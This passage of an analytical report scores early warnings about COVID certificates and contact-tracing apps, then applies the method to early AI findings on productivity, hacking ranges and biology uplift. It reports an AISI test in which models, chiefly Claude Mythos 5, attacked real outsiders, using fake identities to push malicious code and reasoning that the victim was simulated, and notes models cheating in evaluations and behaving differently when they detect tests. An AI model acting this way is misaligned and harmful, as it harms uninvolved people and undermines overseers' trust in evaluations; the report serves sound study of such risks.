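Certificates for travel raised a different problem, because the people they kept out often couldn't get a vaccine. *“You Shall Not Pass” without a Jab* (2022) reports that the WHO opposed vaccine passports because vaccine supplies were limited and nobody had shown that vaccination stopped transmission. Bardosh and colleagues add that rich countries turned away some travellers from poorer ones because of which vaccine they had received. This inequality followed directly from the rules, but none of these works gives a figure for how many people lost a journey, a job or a place to study. Defenders can fairly say that the earlier alternative was quarantine or a closed border for everybody, and that the EU's certificate accepted a negative test or proof of recovery. That helps a traveller whom the EU recognises but does little for one whose vaccine a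 country doesn't accept.

The early reviewers also feared that people would infect themselves on purpose to get a certificate. Drury and colleagues found six surveys from four countries in which between 19% and 31% of people said they might. The higher figures include people who had only slightly considered it. In one Australian survey, about 8% said they were very likely to do it. In a German survey, nobody said they would.

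These surveys date from the spring and early summer of 2020, when infection was the only foreseeable way to get a pass. By the time governments introduced certificates, people could get one much more safely through free vaccination, and many countries also accepted a negative test. In the EU, people who refused vaccination could still qualify by recovering from COVID, and some may have caught it deliberately. Neither of the 2023 syntheses covered deliberate infection, so there is no outcome evidence for or against the warning.

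Research on the whole policy is continuing. *Impact of vaccine mandates and removals on COVID-19 vaccine uptake in Australia* is a protocol for measuring how uptake changed when Australia, France, Italy and California announced their requirements and when they lifted them, with results for different social groups where the data allow. In May 2026 Attwell and Hannah still described the effect of mandates on uptake as a question their team was examining. Both projects cover several kinds of mandate, so they may change the estimated size of the effect of passes, but they may be most useful for showing who responded.

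### Scores

- **Certificates would not raise vaccination and might lower it** (Drury and colleagues, 2021): **failed**. Uptake rose in most places that researchers studied, especially where it had been low. The prediction was right only about people firmly opposed to vaccines, who mostly did not respond.
- **A vaccine passport was feasible** (Royal Society, February 2021): **held**. Dozens of countries ran one.
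- **A roll-out was not justified yet** (Ada Lovelace Institute, February 2021): **held**, as advice for that month. The panel's reasoning left out the effect on vaccination, which turned out to be the best-supported benefit. But Denmark's experience suggests that an incentive achieves little while doses are scarce, so waiting probably cost Britain few vaccinations.
- **Certificates could lead to discrimination and stigma** (Ada Lovelace Institute, April 2020): **held in part**. Passes excluded people by design, and some political leaders abused the unvaccinated in public. Nobody has measured how much lasting harm this did, and the antibody certificates that the warning was about never came into general use.
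- **Holders would take fewer precautions** (Drury and colleagues): **never tested** on people with real certificates.
- **Some people would infect themselves to get a pass** (Drury and colleagues): **never tested**.
- **Travel passes would disadvantage people in countries with few vaccines** (WHO): **held**, though the number of people affected is unknown.
- **Passes would damage trust and put people off future vaccines** (Bardosh and colleagues, 2022): **held in part**. Distrust grew among unvaccinated Danes, but the English trial found no effect on people's plans to have other vaccines.
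- **Passes would make venues safer** (many governments, 2021): **held in part** under Delta, on weak evidence. Under Omicron, England's pass had no visible effect.

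## Warnings about misuse, trust and missing laws

In April 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute warned of scope creep, the risk that officials would find new uses for a record of who had met whom. Foreseeing this risk didn't require infection data. The Institute's follow-up paper two weeks later argued that people would not adopt an app they didn't trust, as SCL reported. It also called for new laws, a gatekeeper and independent scrutiny.

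### Police and contact records

Singapore's TraceTogether app kept an encrypted log of nearby phones for 25 days. Users registered with a phone number and a government ID number, so once an infected user uploaded a log, the health ministry could identify the people in it. Many residents didn't sign up at first because of privacy worries. Sign-ups rose after the government assured residents that it would use the data only against the virus, according to Manila Bulletin's *Singapore admits police can access contact-tracing data* (2021).

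The assurances were wrong because Singapore's police can order anyone to hand over data for a criminal investigation, including TraceTogether data, as Tan (2021) told Parliament in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*. The minister in charge of the programme admitted the next day that he "had not thought of" the criminal procedure law when he gave the assurances (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*).

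By then the police had already asked for the data once, after someone stabbed a jogger to death in May 2020. The suspect didn't have the app on his phone, according to Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site, so there was no log to read.

Within days the government acknowledged its error and promised a law (Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, 2021, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*). Parliament passed it in February, restricting the data to contact tracing and investigations of seven categories of serious crime. The Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted to keep app data out of court altogether. In April 2022 the home affairs minister reported that the police had not used the data in any investigation since the murder case (Shanmugam, 2022, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*). Either the new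 law or the public outcry may explain this.

Germany had a stricter law, but authorities in Mainz broke it. In November 2021 a man died after a fall outside a restaurant in the city, where guests had checked in with Luca, a privately run app that logged visits to venues by QR code. Police and prosecutors asked the local health office for the guests' details, the office got them from the app's operator, and the police questioned 21 people. By law, officials could use such data only for contact tracing, and the authorities involved admitted the breach, according to LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022), a press release from the state's data protection commissioner. The commissioner was worried that the prosecutors' office and the health office had either not known the law or ignored it.

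Luca also had a technical safeguard. Nobody could decrypt the data unless the health office and the restaurant both agreed, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022). 9to5Mac (2022) reported that the police apparently got round this by faking an infection at the restaurant.

Germany's national Bluetooth app ran on the Apple and Google system, which doesn't track location, so the police could not have used it to find out who was in the restaurant. The same police force, under the same law, could get names from one system but not the other. This comparison is better evidence for the decentralised design than one between countries, because countries that chose that design often also had stronger privacy laws.

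### How common misuse was

In its 2023 survey of 34 countries, the Ada Lovelace Institute came across no misuse of any app built on the Apple and Google system. It described only a few cases involving other systems.

The survey gives no evidence for its summary's claim that US app data was sold to third parties. Its chapter on apps describes only a May 2020 finding by Jumbo, a company that makes a privacy app, that North Dakota's app was sharing users' locations with Foursquare. Foursquare helps advertisers target people in particular places, so this was a commercial use of the data.

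The most serious allegation comes from China, where about 900 million people had a mandatory health code that determined whether they could move around. In June 2022, people trying to protest over their frozen bank deposits said their codes had turned red, which meant 14 days of quarantine. If they were right, officials used a health system to confine people for political reasons, which is far worse than questioning witnesses.

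The count of four countries out of 34 is a minimum, because the Institute relied on press coverage, published research and expert workshops, and police forces rarely publicise such requests. The Singapore case became public because an MP asked a question, and the Mainz case only when the press reported it weeks later. Luca's operator told DW that it often received police requests and routinely refused them.

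After the Mainz case, politicians in other German states asked whether their own police had done the same. Officials told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin (2022), the city's parliament, that they knew of no such requests but could not search for them automatically. Police units in Bavaria also knew of no cases, according to an answer to the Bayerischer Landtag, but officials refused to check every file by hand because it would take too long. A member of the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin stated in another question that police in Baden-Württemberg had also asked health offices for Luca data.

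The warning about scope creep **held up** for systems that stored identifiable records. Known cases were rare, and outside China the direct harm seems to have been small, but one case broke a promise made to more than four million people. For apps that kept no such records, the warning **did not hold up**, as far as anyone has found, though critics point out that outsiders can't easily verify what Apple and Google do with the data.

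### What happened to the systems afterwards

The Institute also wanted the law to require governments to delete app data after a set period. Governments differed widely in what they did after the emergency ended.

| System | What became of it |
|---|---|
| NHS COVID-19 app | Closed in April 2023. The authorities deleted personal data but may keep anonymous analytical data for up to 20 years. |
| TraceTogether, Singapore | On standby from February 2023, then shut down. The government had deleted the data by February 2024, except for the murder case. |
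| Aarogya Setu, India | Became the national health app in 2022. |
| Tawakkalna, Saudi Arabia | Became a digital identity system. |
| EU Digital COVID Certificate | The EU law expired in June 2023, and WHO took up the system as the basis for a global network of health certificates. |

Singapore's law required the government to delete the data but let a minister decide when. When the government stopped collecting data in early 2023, it kept users' registration details in case a dangerous variant appeared (Gov.sg, *Exiting the Acute Phase of Pandemic*). Almost a year later, the minister decided that the systems were no longer needed, and the government dismantled them. Police will keep the data from the murder case indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry*, 2024).

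India shows what can happen without a law. In spring 2020 the government ordered public and private sector employees to install Aarogya Setu, which recorded location as well as Bluetooth contacts. After a court challenge, it changed the order to a "best effort" request. The group responsible for the rules on data sharing dissolved in September 2020 and the rules expired in May 2022, but the app continued. The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey also lists India among the countries that closed their apps and deleted the data, which is hard to reconcile with the app continuing.

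New uses aren't always harmful. A national health app might serve people well, and the WHO network is still used for health certificates. But people had agreed to different uses, and in India nobody had clear authority over the change. The fear that systems would outlive the emergency **held only in part**, because Britain, Australia, Canada and several other countries closed their apps.

### Trust and uptake

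The Institute's claim that people wouldn't adopt an untrustworthy app is harder to score, though some evidence supports it. In June 2020 France's digital minister reported that tens of thousands of people a day were uninstalling the national app, and said they had lost confidence in it because it worked badly. In a British survey that the Institute cites, 42% of Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents had downloaded the NHS app, compared with 50% of white respondents. The minority ethnic respondents were also more worried about how the government would use their data and trusted the NHS less. Neither finding proves that distrust was the cause, because people also avoid an app if they can't afford to isolate or have an old phone.

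Singapore is a counterexample, because participation in TraceTogether rose after the police disclosure. An opposition MP warned after the disclosure that it could lead fewer people to join (Giam, in *TraceTogether and police investigations*), and in the following month 350 people asked the government to delete their data, according to another Mothership (2021) report. By the end of April 2021, 4.9 million people were in the programme, about 92% of the population over the age of six, up from 78% of residents in January. Only 1,155 users had asked to leave, about one in 4,300 (Balakrishnan, 2021, *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*).

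Those figures are weak evidence of trust, because the government had announced that people would need the app or a small Bluetooth token to enter public venues. A resident who no longer trusted the government but wanted to go shopping would still have signed up. The Cyber Post thought the announcement had probably also driven the earlier jump from about 40% in September 2020.

Better privacy protection did not guarantee public trust. The NHS app could not track anyone's location, but participants in British research imagined that contact-tracing apps could "see" their every move. In a 2022 article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Mevsimler blamed poor government communication and noted that millions of people may have downloaded the NHS app without switching it on. Some may have distrusted it, but others may not have finished setting it up.

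The claim about uptake **held in part**, because trust seems to have mattered where people had a choice. The Institute also warned that a bad app could damage trust in later public health technology, but this was **never tested**. In 2023 the Institute still listed the effect on public attitudes as an open question.

### Gatekeeper, law and scrutiny

The British government did not adopt the Ada Lovelace Institute's main institutional proposals. According to the Institute's page on the review's influence, four organisations offered to set up GATE, the proposed expert gatekeeper, but it never started work. Ministers did not appoint the independent scrutineer, and Parliament passed no Act specifically for the app, which ran under existing data protection law. The Institute's 2023 survey nevertheless lists the UK among the few countries with specific rules for these technologies, a description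 that fits the certificates better than the app.

The Institute was right that existing law would leave gaps, as Singapore's ministers discovered. But the Mainz case shows that a clear ban doesn't prevent misuse when the officials who hold the data are willing to break it. The ban did, however, make the breach undeniable and give the commissioner grounds to act. Laws also seem to have helped in closing systems down, since TraceTogether had a legal route to deletion and Aarogya Setu didn't.

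There is a good case for establishing a gatekeeper by law. An independent body could have refused to approve an app until the government had decided what would count as success. In the Institute's 2020 public deliberation, participants wanted independent experts to review the NHS app. A body created by an Act would also be harder to ignore or quietly dissolve than one that a minister could close at will, as in India.

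The main objection is delay. If GATE had held back the second NHS app in autumn 2020, each week of delay could have led to several hundred more deaths. Gatekeepers also have an incentive to be too cautious, because people blame them for approving a harmful app but rarely notice the deaths caused by rejecting a useful one. Ministers, who answer to voters, might reasonably want to decide themselves.

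Passing the law need not have taken long, since Singapore announced its bill on 8 January 2021 and enacted it the next month. A more serious problem is that GATE would have decided whether to launch an app, but the misuse in Singapore and Germany happened after launch. An expert panel in early 2020 could have approved TraceTogether in good faith, just as Balakrishnan gave his assurances. A body with the power to set conditions, inspect systems in use and order them shut down would have addressed more of what went wrong. It could also have let an app launch while researchers were still collecting evidence.

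### Whether the reviews changed policy

The British government's switch to the Apple and Google system in June 2020 gave critics of central records most of what they wanted, but the timing doesn't suggest that the reviews caused it. Apple and Google announced their system ten days before the Ada Lovelace Institute published its review. The government began its trial of a centralised app two weeks after the review, and the Institute complained at the time that ministers had not answered its concerns. The official reason for the switch was technical.

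Privacy arguments may still have affected the British app indirectly, by influencing the two companies. The companies refused to change their software for centralised apps, citing users' privacy, and academic researchers had been proposing decentralised designs that April. France faced the same obstacle and many of the same criticisms but kept its centralised design, so neither was enough to determine a country's choice.

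So the most effective protection against scope creep came from two companies, not Parliament. Michael Veale, a digital rights academic, thought the system was great for individual privacy but that the power it gave the companies "should give us sleepless nights". The companies would also have refused a government with a better reason than Britain's for wanting central records.

The Institute's page about its influence makes modest claims and doesn't mention the switch. It lists those who cited the review or invited the Institute's staff to meetings, including the Information Commissioner's Office, the Biometrics Commissioner and the organisers of a roundtable for Canada's chief science adviser. It cites an unnamed media source as evidence that the review reached SAGE, the government's scientific advisers. Officials therefore probably read the review, but the page doesn't identify any decision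 that the review changed.

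## How early findings about AI have aged

Governments want quick advice on AI, as they did on contact-tracing apps, because they have to make decisions before good data exist. Some early findings about AI are now old enough to check, using the same four categories as for the COVID claims (held, held in part, failed, never tested). The cases concern programmers' productivity, hacking, laboratory biology and a safety test that went wrong. These cases happen to have later evidence, so we can't use them to estimate how often early AI findings hold up in general.

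### Who produces fast advice on AI

The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent to the COVID evidence reviews. Around 100 experts, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarise existing research. An interim edition came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The team also issued two short updates on particular topics in October and November 2025, which makes the report partly a living review. The United Nations chose a slower pace when its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts in August 2025. The panel is to publish one summary report a year, without recommending particular policies.

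Government institutes run their own experiments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published about 40 posts on its blog between February and October 2026, some of them announcements. It published its test of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, within two weeks of the model's announcement on 7 April.

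Developers are faster still, publishing a safety document called a system card when they release a model. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) to be low. OpenAI, citing its own and outside testing, described its GPT-6 Astra as much harder than earlier models to talk out of its safeguards. A company that writes a system card also sells the model and decides what to test. Several evaluators of the NHS app had helped build or design it, but they were not selling it to the public.

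### Programmers' productivity

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, published in July 2025, reports a trial by METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on real tasks from their own open-source projects, and the trial randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an estimated range of 2% to 39%. Afterwards the programmers still believed that AI had made them faster.

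The result surprised people because earlier studies, often using artificial tasks, had mostly found that AI sped programmers up. It came from a small group of programmers working on code they already knew well, with the AI tools available from February to June 2025.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part before, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) reported these figures in February and called them an unreliable signal, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some would not join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who did held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, which were probably the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150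 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

When a technology becomes popular, researchers can run out of non-users to compare with users. Researchers on COVID immunity had a similar problem once almost everyone had caught the virus or been vaccinated.

Other measures show much bigger gains. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median reported increase was threefold for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for the value of work. But the same respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial involved different people doing different work, but the mismatch is still a reason to discount the survey. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group.

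METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that AI had more than doubled each researcher's output, based on Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group, used AI models to estimate how long work on one OpenAI project would have taken without AI. It found a small but growing share of days on which contributors produced more than an experienced programmer could in 24 hours without AI.

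All of this suggests that by 2026 AI was speeding programmers up. How much is unclear, since estimates run from 4% less time per task to three times the speed.

### Simulated networks

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into and move through. In early 2026 it tested seven models on two ranges. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network.

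The second range, Cooling Tower, was still unsolved. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Advice to a minister in April that the harder range was out of reach would have been wrong by mid-May.

In May AISI also reported that the length of hacking tasks that models could finish on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. An annual panel that finished writing in March would not have covered any of this until the following year.

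Failures are harder to interpret than successes. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out its "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reported a sharp increase in ability but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The model succeeded at all of Irregular's individual tests of network attacks, up from 94% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but at only about half of those on evasion, hardly better than Sol. These findings don't conflict with OpenAI's statement, because OpenAI had only declined to rule the level out. Irregular's results come from one set of tests and don't establish the limit of what the model can do.

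### Novices in a laboratory

The biology case is a better experiment than almost anything in the COVID record. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they tried to complete tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

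Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and one more success in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before they failed. When the team pooled all the tasks, it estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by about 40%, but the range was wide, from a 26% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

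The trial was too small to reliably detect the effect it was looking for. The team had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. "No significant difference" here means much the same as "largely unproven" did in Cochrane's review of contact tracing.

The laboratory trial also tested models that were soon out of date. Its last session was on 22 August 2025, and the companies had newer models by the time of the paper, which is dated 18 February 2026. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. In another 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices answering biology questions on a computer were right about 5% of the time without AI and more than 17% with it.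 That fits the view that AI helps more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. It is also consistent with the laboratory trial, where participants in both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource. Neither study shows what a novice could do in a laboratory with the models of December 2026.

### The test that went wrong

In July 2026 AISI was running a routine hacking test in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards, as was then its normal practice. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. Staff stopped the tests within an hour, and AISI published its *Incident Report* (2026) a week later.

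In 10 of 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI suggested that the causes included the difficulty of the task, a faulty setup that made the task look impossible in some runs, and the lack of any instruction to leave outsiders alone. It said it did not know how likely such behaviour was in other conditions, or how far the model had believed the scenario was fictional. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the second caveat the same day. Caveats to the WHO's April 2020 statement on immunity did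 not reach the public as quickly.

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. The explanation changed more than the basic counts did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, which matches the first report.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, written for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, adding more and more information that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they did so, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked every time they let it carry on with the task. Its written reasoning often included bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, but no clearly bad arguments that the maintainer was real.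 The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think it may come from training that rewards finishing tasks, though their evidence for this cause is indirect because they had no access to the details of that training.

They also tested the suggestion that clear instructions would have helped. The model had attacked in every run without a section telling it not to, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs after they added one. The instruction made a large difference, but a security team could hardly rely on it.

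The first report's caution about how common the behaviour was turned out to be sensible. Across 100 other simulated scenarios, six of the eight models tested sometimes tried to plant malicious code on an outsider, including Mythos 5 in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. These scenarios began after the model had failed several times, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in everyday use. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret because the model usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

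Anthropic's newer models hardly ever behaved this way. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether this is due to better training or a greater tendency to notice a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer models suspected a test much more often, but could not separate the two explanations.

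Anthropic's tone also changed. Its August statement was about how to evaluate capable AI agents safely. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that by October the company judged the model's own conduct severe. It is hard to say whether that contradicts the "low" risk in the system card, because low overall risk is compatible with one failed attack in a test with the safeguards off, and with almost any other event short of a disaster.

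In a related case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained access to real systems in three incidents during tests by an outside partner. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 records, a shortcut it took to publish quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search left out a set of records that contained a fourth incident. This was much like the failure of a rapid review that searches only one database, but Anthropic went back and searched roughly 481 million records, finding no other incidents as serious.

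### Scores at two dates

Like the immunity claims, each finding needs one score for its own date and another for the present.

| Early claim | As worded, for its date | Taken as a claim about AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI slows experienced programmers down (METR, July 2025) | **Held**, though the effect could have been close to zero | **Failed**: later measures point to a gain of unknown size |
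| A model can take over a small, weakly defended network (AISI, April 2026) | **Held** | **Held**, but models can now do much more |
| No model has completed AISI's harder network, Cooling Tower (April 2026) | **Held** | **Failed**: a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it a month later |
| AI did not significantly help novices to complete laboratory work (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) | **Held**, but a large benefit was still possible | **Never tested** |
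| Models attacked real outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, without known harm (AISI, August 2026) | **Held** | **Held in part**: many models do similar things in simulations, but newer ones from Anthropic rarely do |

### Four comparisons with COVID

Early findings last longer when the thing they describe stays the same. The NHS app changed little in two and a half years, apart from its warning rules, so an estimate from its first three months was still informative a year later. Research on immune protection from earlier variants was sound, but Omicron made much of it obsolete within weeks. Such rapid change is normal in AI. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks before the end of the biology trial, and Mythos Preview improved within a month of its first evaluation.

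Apple and Google's system hid individual warnings from researchers, but governments published cases and deaths every day, and any academic could analyse them. There is no such public count of what AI models do. Only Anthropic could search its 481 million records, and outsiders get access by agreement. Anthropic signed a contract giving METR wide access for an initial eight weeks, and AISI and Anthropic let a small number of researchers on each side read the unredacted records of the July incident. AISI was in an unusually good position because the incident had happened on its own computers.

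Early tests of AI models tend to underestimate what the models can do. A model that completes a task in a fair test can clearly do it, but when a model fails, the testers may not have found the right way to get it to succeed, a process they call elicitation. A model can also fail by chance. One that succeeds once in ten attempts on average has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. AISI has found that models score higher when given more computing power per task, so a low limit can make a model look weaker than it is.

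There are exceptions. AISI found models cheating in all its hacking evaluations, and cheating can inflate scores. Predictions of how much AI will help people can also easily be too high. The experts surveyed alongside the biology trial expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed, five times the actual rate.

Tests of how models behave can mislead in either direction. A model may behave better than usual if it recognises a safety test, and worse if it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. The COVID reviewers did not face this problem, because phones do not change their behaviour when they are studied.

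COVID infections showed up in official statistics within days, and the first good estimate of the NHS app's effect took 33 weeks. AI test scores arrive even faster, but they measure ability, not real-world effects. Productivity takes months to measure, and a serious misuse might not happen for years or might go unrecognised. The outside actions in AISI's test began on 25 July, and staff noticed them three days later only because of a general security alert.

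### Reasons for and against using the COVID record

The case for applying the COVID record to AI is that most of the mistakes were human errors that could occur with any technology. People repeated the 60% figure for app uptake without its conditions, and they could just as easily repeat "AI makes programmers slower" without its date. Readers confused a lack of evidence with evidence of no effect, which is an obvious way to misread the biology trial. People were also bad at predicting or describing their own behaviour. Surveys before vaccine passports pointed the wrong way, and METR's programmers thought they had sped up when they had slowed down.

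The British record also covers only a handful of reviews, mostly from 2020 and 2021, about apps and certificates whose basic workings reviewers could understand from a technical description. Nobody can tell from an AI model's design whether it will attack a stranger's software project. The reviewers foresaw some misuse of contact records, but they only had to ask who would hold the data and what the law allowed, so their success is less encouraging for AI than it looks.

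Another difference is whether a government can undo a decision. Launching the NHS app without waiting for proof was reasonable partly because officials could switch it off at any time. An employer who gives programmers an AI tool can also withdraw it. But a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't take them back. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading private ones at hacking. If that gap holds, models about as capable as GPT-6 Astra could be freely available by spring 2027, and a government that waited to see what harm they did could not withdraw them.

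## How to weigh and lay out fast advice on AI

A government that waits for firm evidence about an AI system may act too late to prevent harm, but if it acts early, its rules may not work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". The COVID reviews don't solve it, but they suggest which statements in a hurried review a minister can rely on, and how reviewers can help people who read the advice a year after it was written.

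### How far to trust each kind of claim

The COVID reviewers made five kinds of claim, and some held up much better than others. The weights below are judgements based on a few dozen scored claims, so they are more useful for ranking claims than for calculations.

| Kind of claim | Weight | A COVID claim | An AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the evidence | High on the day, then falling | There is insufficient evidence for contact-tracing apps: **held**, until studies appeared in May 2021 | No model has completed AISI's harder network: **held** in April 2026, **failed** a month later |
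| Mechanism | High for the direction, low for the size | Phones will register contacts whom patients can't name: **held** | Spending more computing power on each problem may get round models' earlier limits: **held** |
| Number | Low without its conditions | An app needs 60% uptake to be useful: **failed** | AI makes experienced programmers 19% slower: **held** for early 2025, **failed** for 2026 |
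| Predicted harm | High that it could happen, low on how often | Officials will find new uses for contact records: **held** where systems stored identifiable records | AI could help novices with the laboratory work of making a virus: **never tested** on current models |
| Recommendation | No higher than the weakest claim behind it | Hold off, because an app's risks outweigh its value: **held in part** | Tell models to leave outsiders alone: **held in part**, since attacks in a simulation fell from every run to 3 of 25 |

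Statements about which studies exist deserve the most trust because anyone can check them on the day the advice is published. But they go out of date without warning, and with AI this can happen within a month.

Claims about how something works lasted longer. People couldn't name strangers on a train in 2020 and still can't. The AI claim in that row comes from *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). After the writing was finished on 5 December 2024 but before publication, OpenAI released early results from o3, a model that used more computing power on each problem. Bengio added a note suggesting that this approach might overcome earlier limitations. In October 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) listed it among the main causes of that year's progress. But knowing how something works doesn't tell you how much difference it will make. Australia's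 COVIDSafe app registered strangers but found only 17 close contacts that the tracers had missed.

Numbers held up worst, mostly because people repeated them without their conditions. That mistake is easy to make with AI reports. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems succeeded half the time on some coding tasks that take people more than two hours. In February 2026, they wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. The two figures assume different success rates, so a reader who compared only the times would wrongly think AI had become four times worse in four months. Forecasts of how people will behave deserve even less weight. Surveys wrongly suggested that vaccine passports would not raise vaccination, and experts expected novices with AI to succeed in the laboratory five times as often as they did.

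Reviewers were good at spotting harms that followed from a system's design, such as misuse of a central list of contacts, but they could not tell how common the misuse would be. Harms are harder to predict from an AI model's design, so a warning deserves more weight if it explains the steps that would lead to the harm.

A recommendation can't be more reliable than the claims it depends on. The Ada Lovelace Institute's advice to hold off combined a solid statement about missing research with a guess about how much good an app would do, and the guess proved wrong for the second NHS app. Recommendations also depend on values that no study can settle, such as how much privacy to give up to prevent a death.

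### What a warning is worth

To see how a decision-maker might use these weights, suppose a government department is considering an AI system that processes benefit claims. Before seeing any advice, officials think there is a 25% chance that it would do more harm than good, for instance by wrongly rejecting claims. They commission a rapid review, and the reviewers advise against buying the system.

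How much that should change the officials' minds depends on two rates. The hit rate is the share of harmful systems that reviewers warn against, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound systems they warn against. As an example, we assume rates of 80% and 40% and consider 100 systems like this one.

1. Of the 25 harmful systems, reviewers warn against 20.
2. Of the 75 sound systems, they warn against 30.
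3. Of the 50 warnings, 20 are about harmful systems, so the chance that this one is harmful is now 40%.

In general, if *p* is the officials' starting estimate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the new estimate is

*p* × *h* ÷ [*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

"Insufficient evidence" is true of almost any new technology, so a 40% false-alarm rate need not be an insult to reviewers. If they would reach that verdict on 95% of harmful systems and 90% of sound ones, it would be accurate but would raise the officials' estimate of the chance that this system is harmful only from 25% to 26%.

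Nobody can work out the real hit and false-alarm rates from the COVID record. The Institute's April 2020 warning was right about the first NHS app and wrong about the second.

Now suppose a sound system would save £1 million a month and a harmful one would cost £2 million a month. Over the next year, the department can do one of three things:

- **Launch without measuring.** Nobody notices any faults until the year is over.
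- **Wait eight months.** By then, evidence from elsewhere shows whether the system is sound, and the department makes the right choice. (The first good estimate for the NHS app took about that long after its launch.)
- **Launch and measure.** Measurement costs £0.5 million and gives a clear answer after three months. The department then switches off a harmful system.

The table shows what each option costs compared with making the right choice at the start, in millions of pounds.

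| Option | If the system is sound | If it is harmful | Expected cost before the warning (25%) | Expected cost after it (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch without measuring | 0 | 24 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| Wait eight months | 8 | 0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Launch and measure | 0.5 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Before the warning, waiting costs the same as launching without measuring. After the warning, waiting costs half as much as launching without measuring. But launching with measurement costs least in both columns, so the warning doesn't change what the department should do. The reviewers would have helped more by working out what to measure.

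Several changes would make waiting the better choice:

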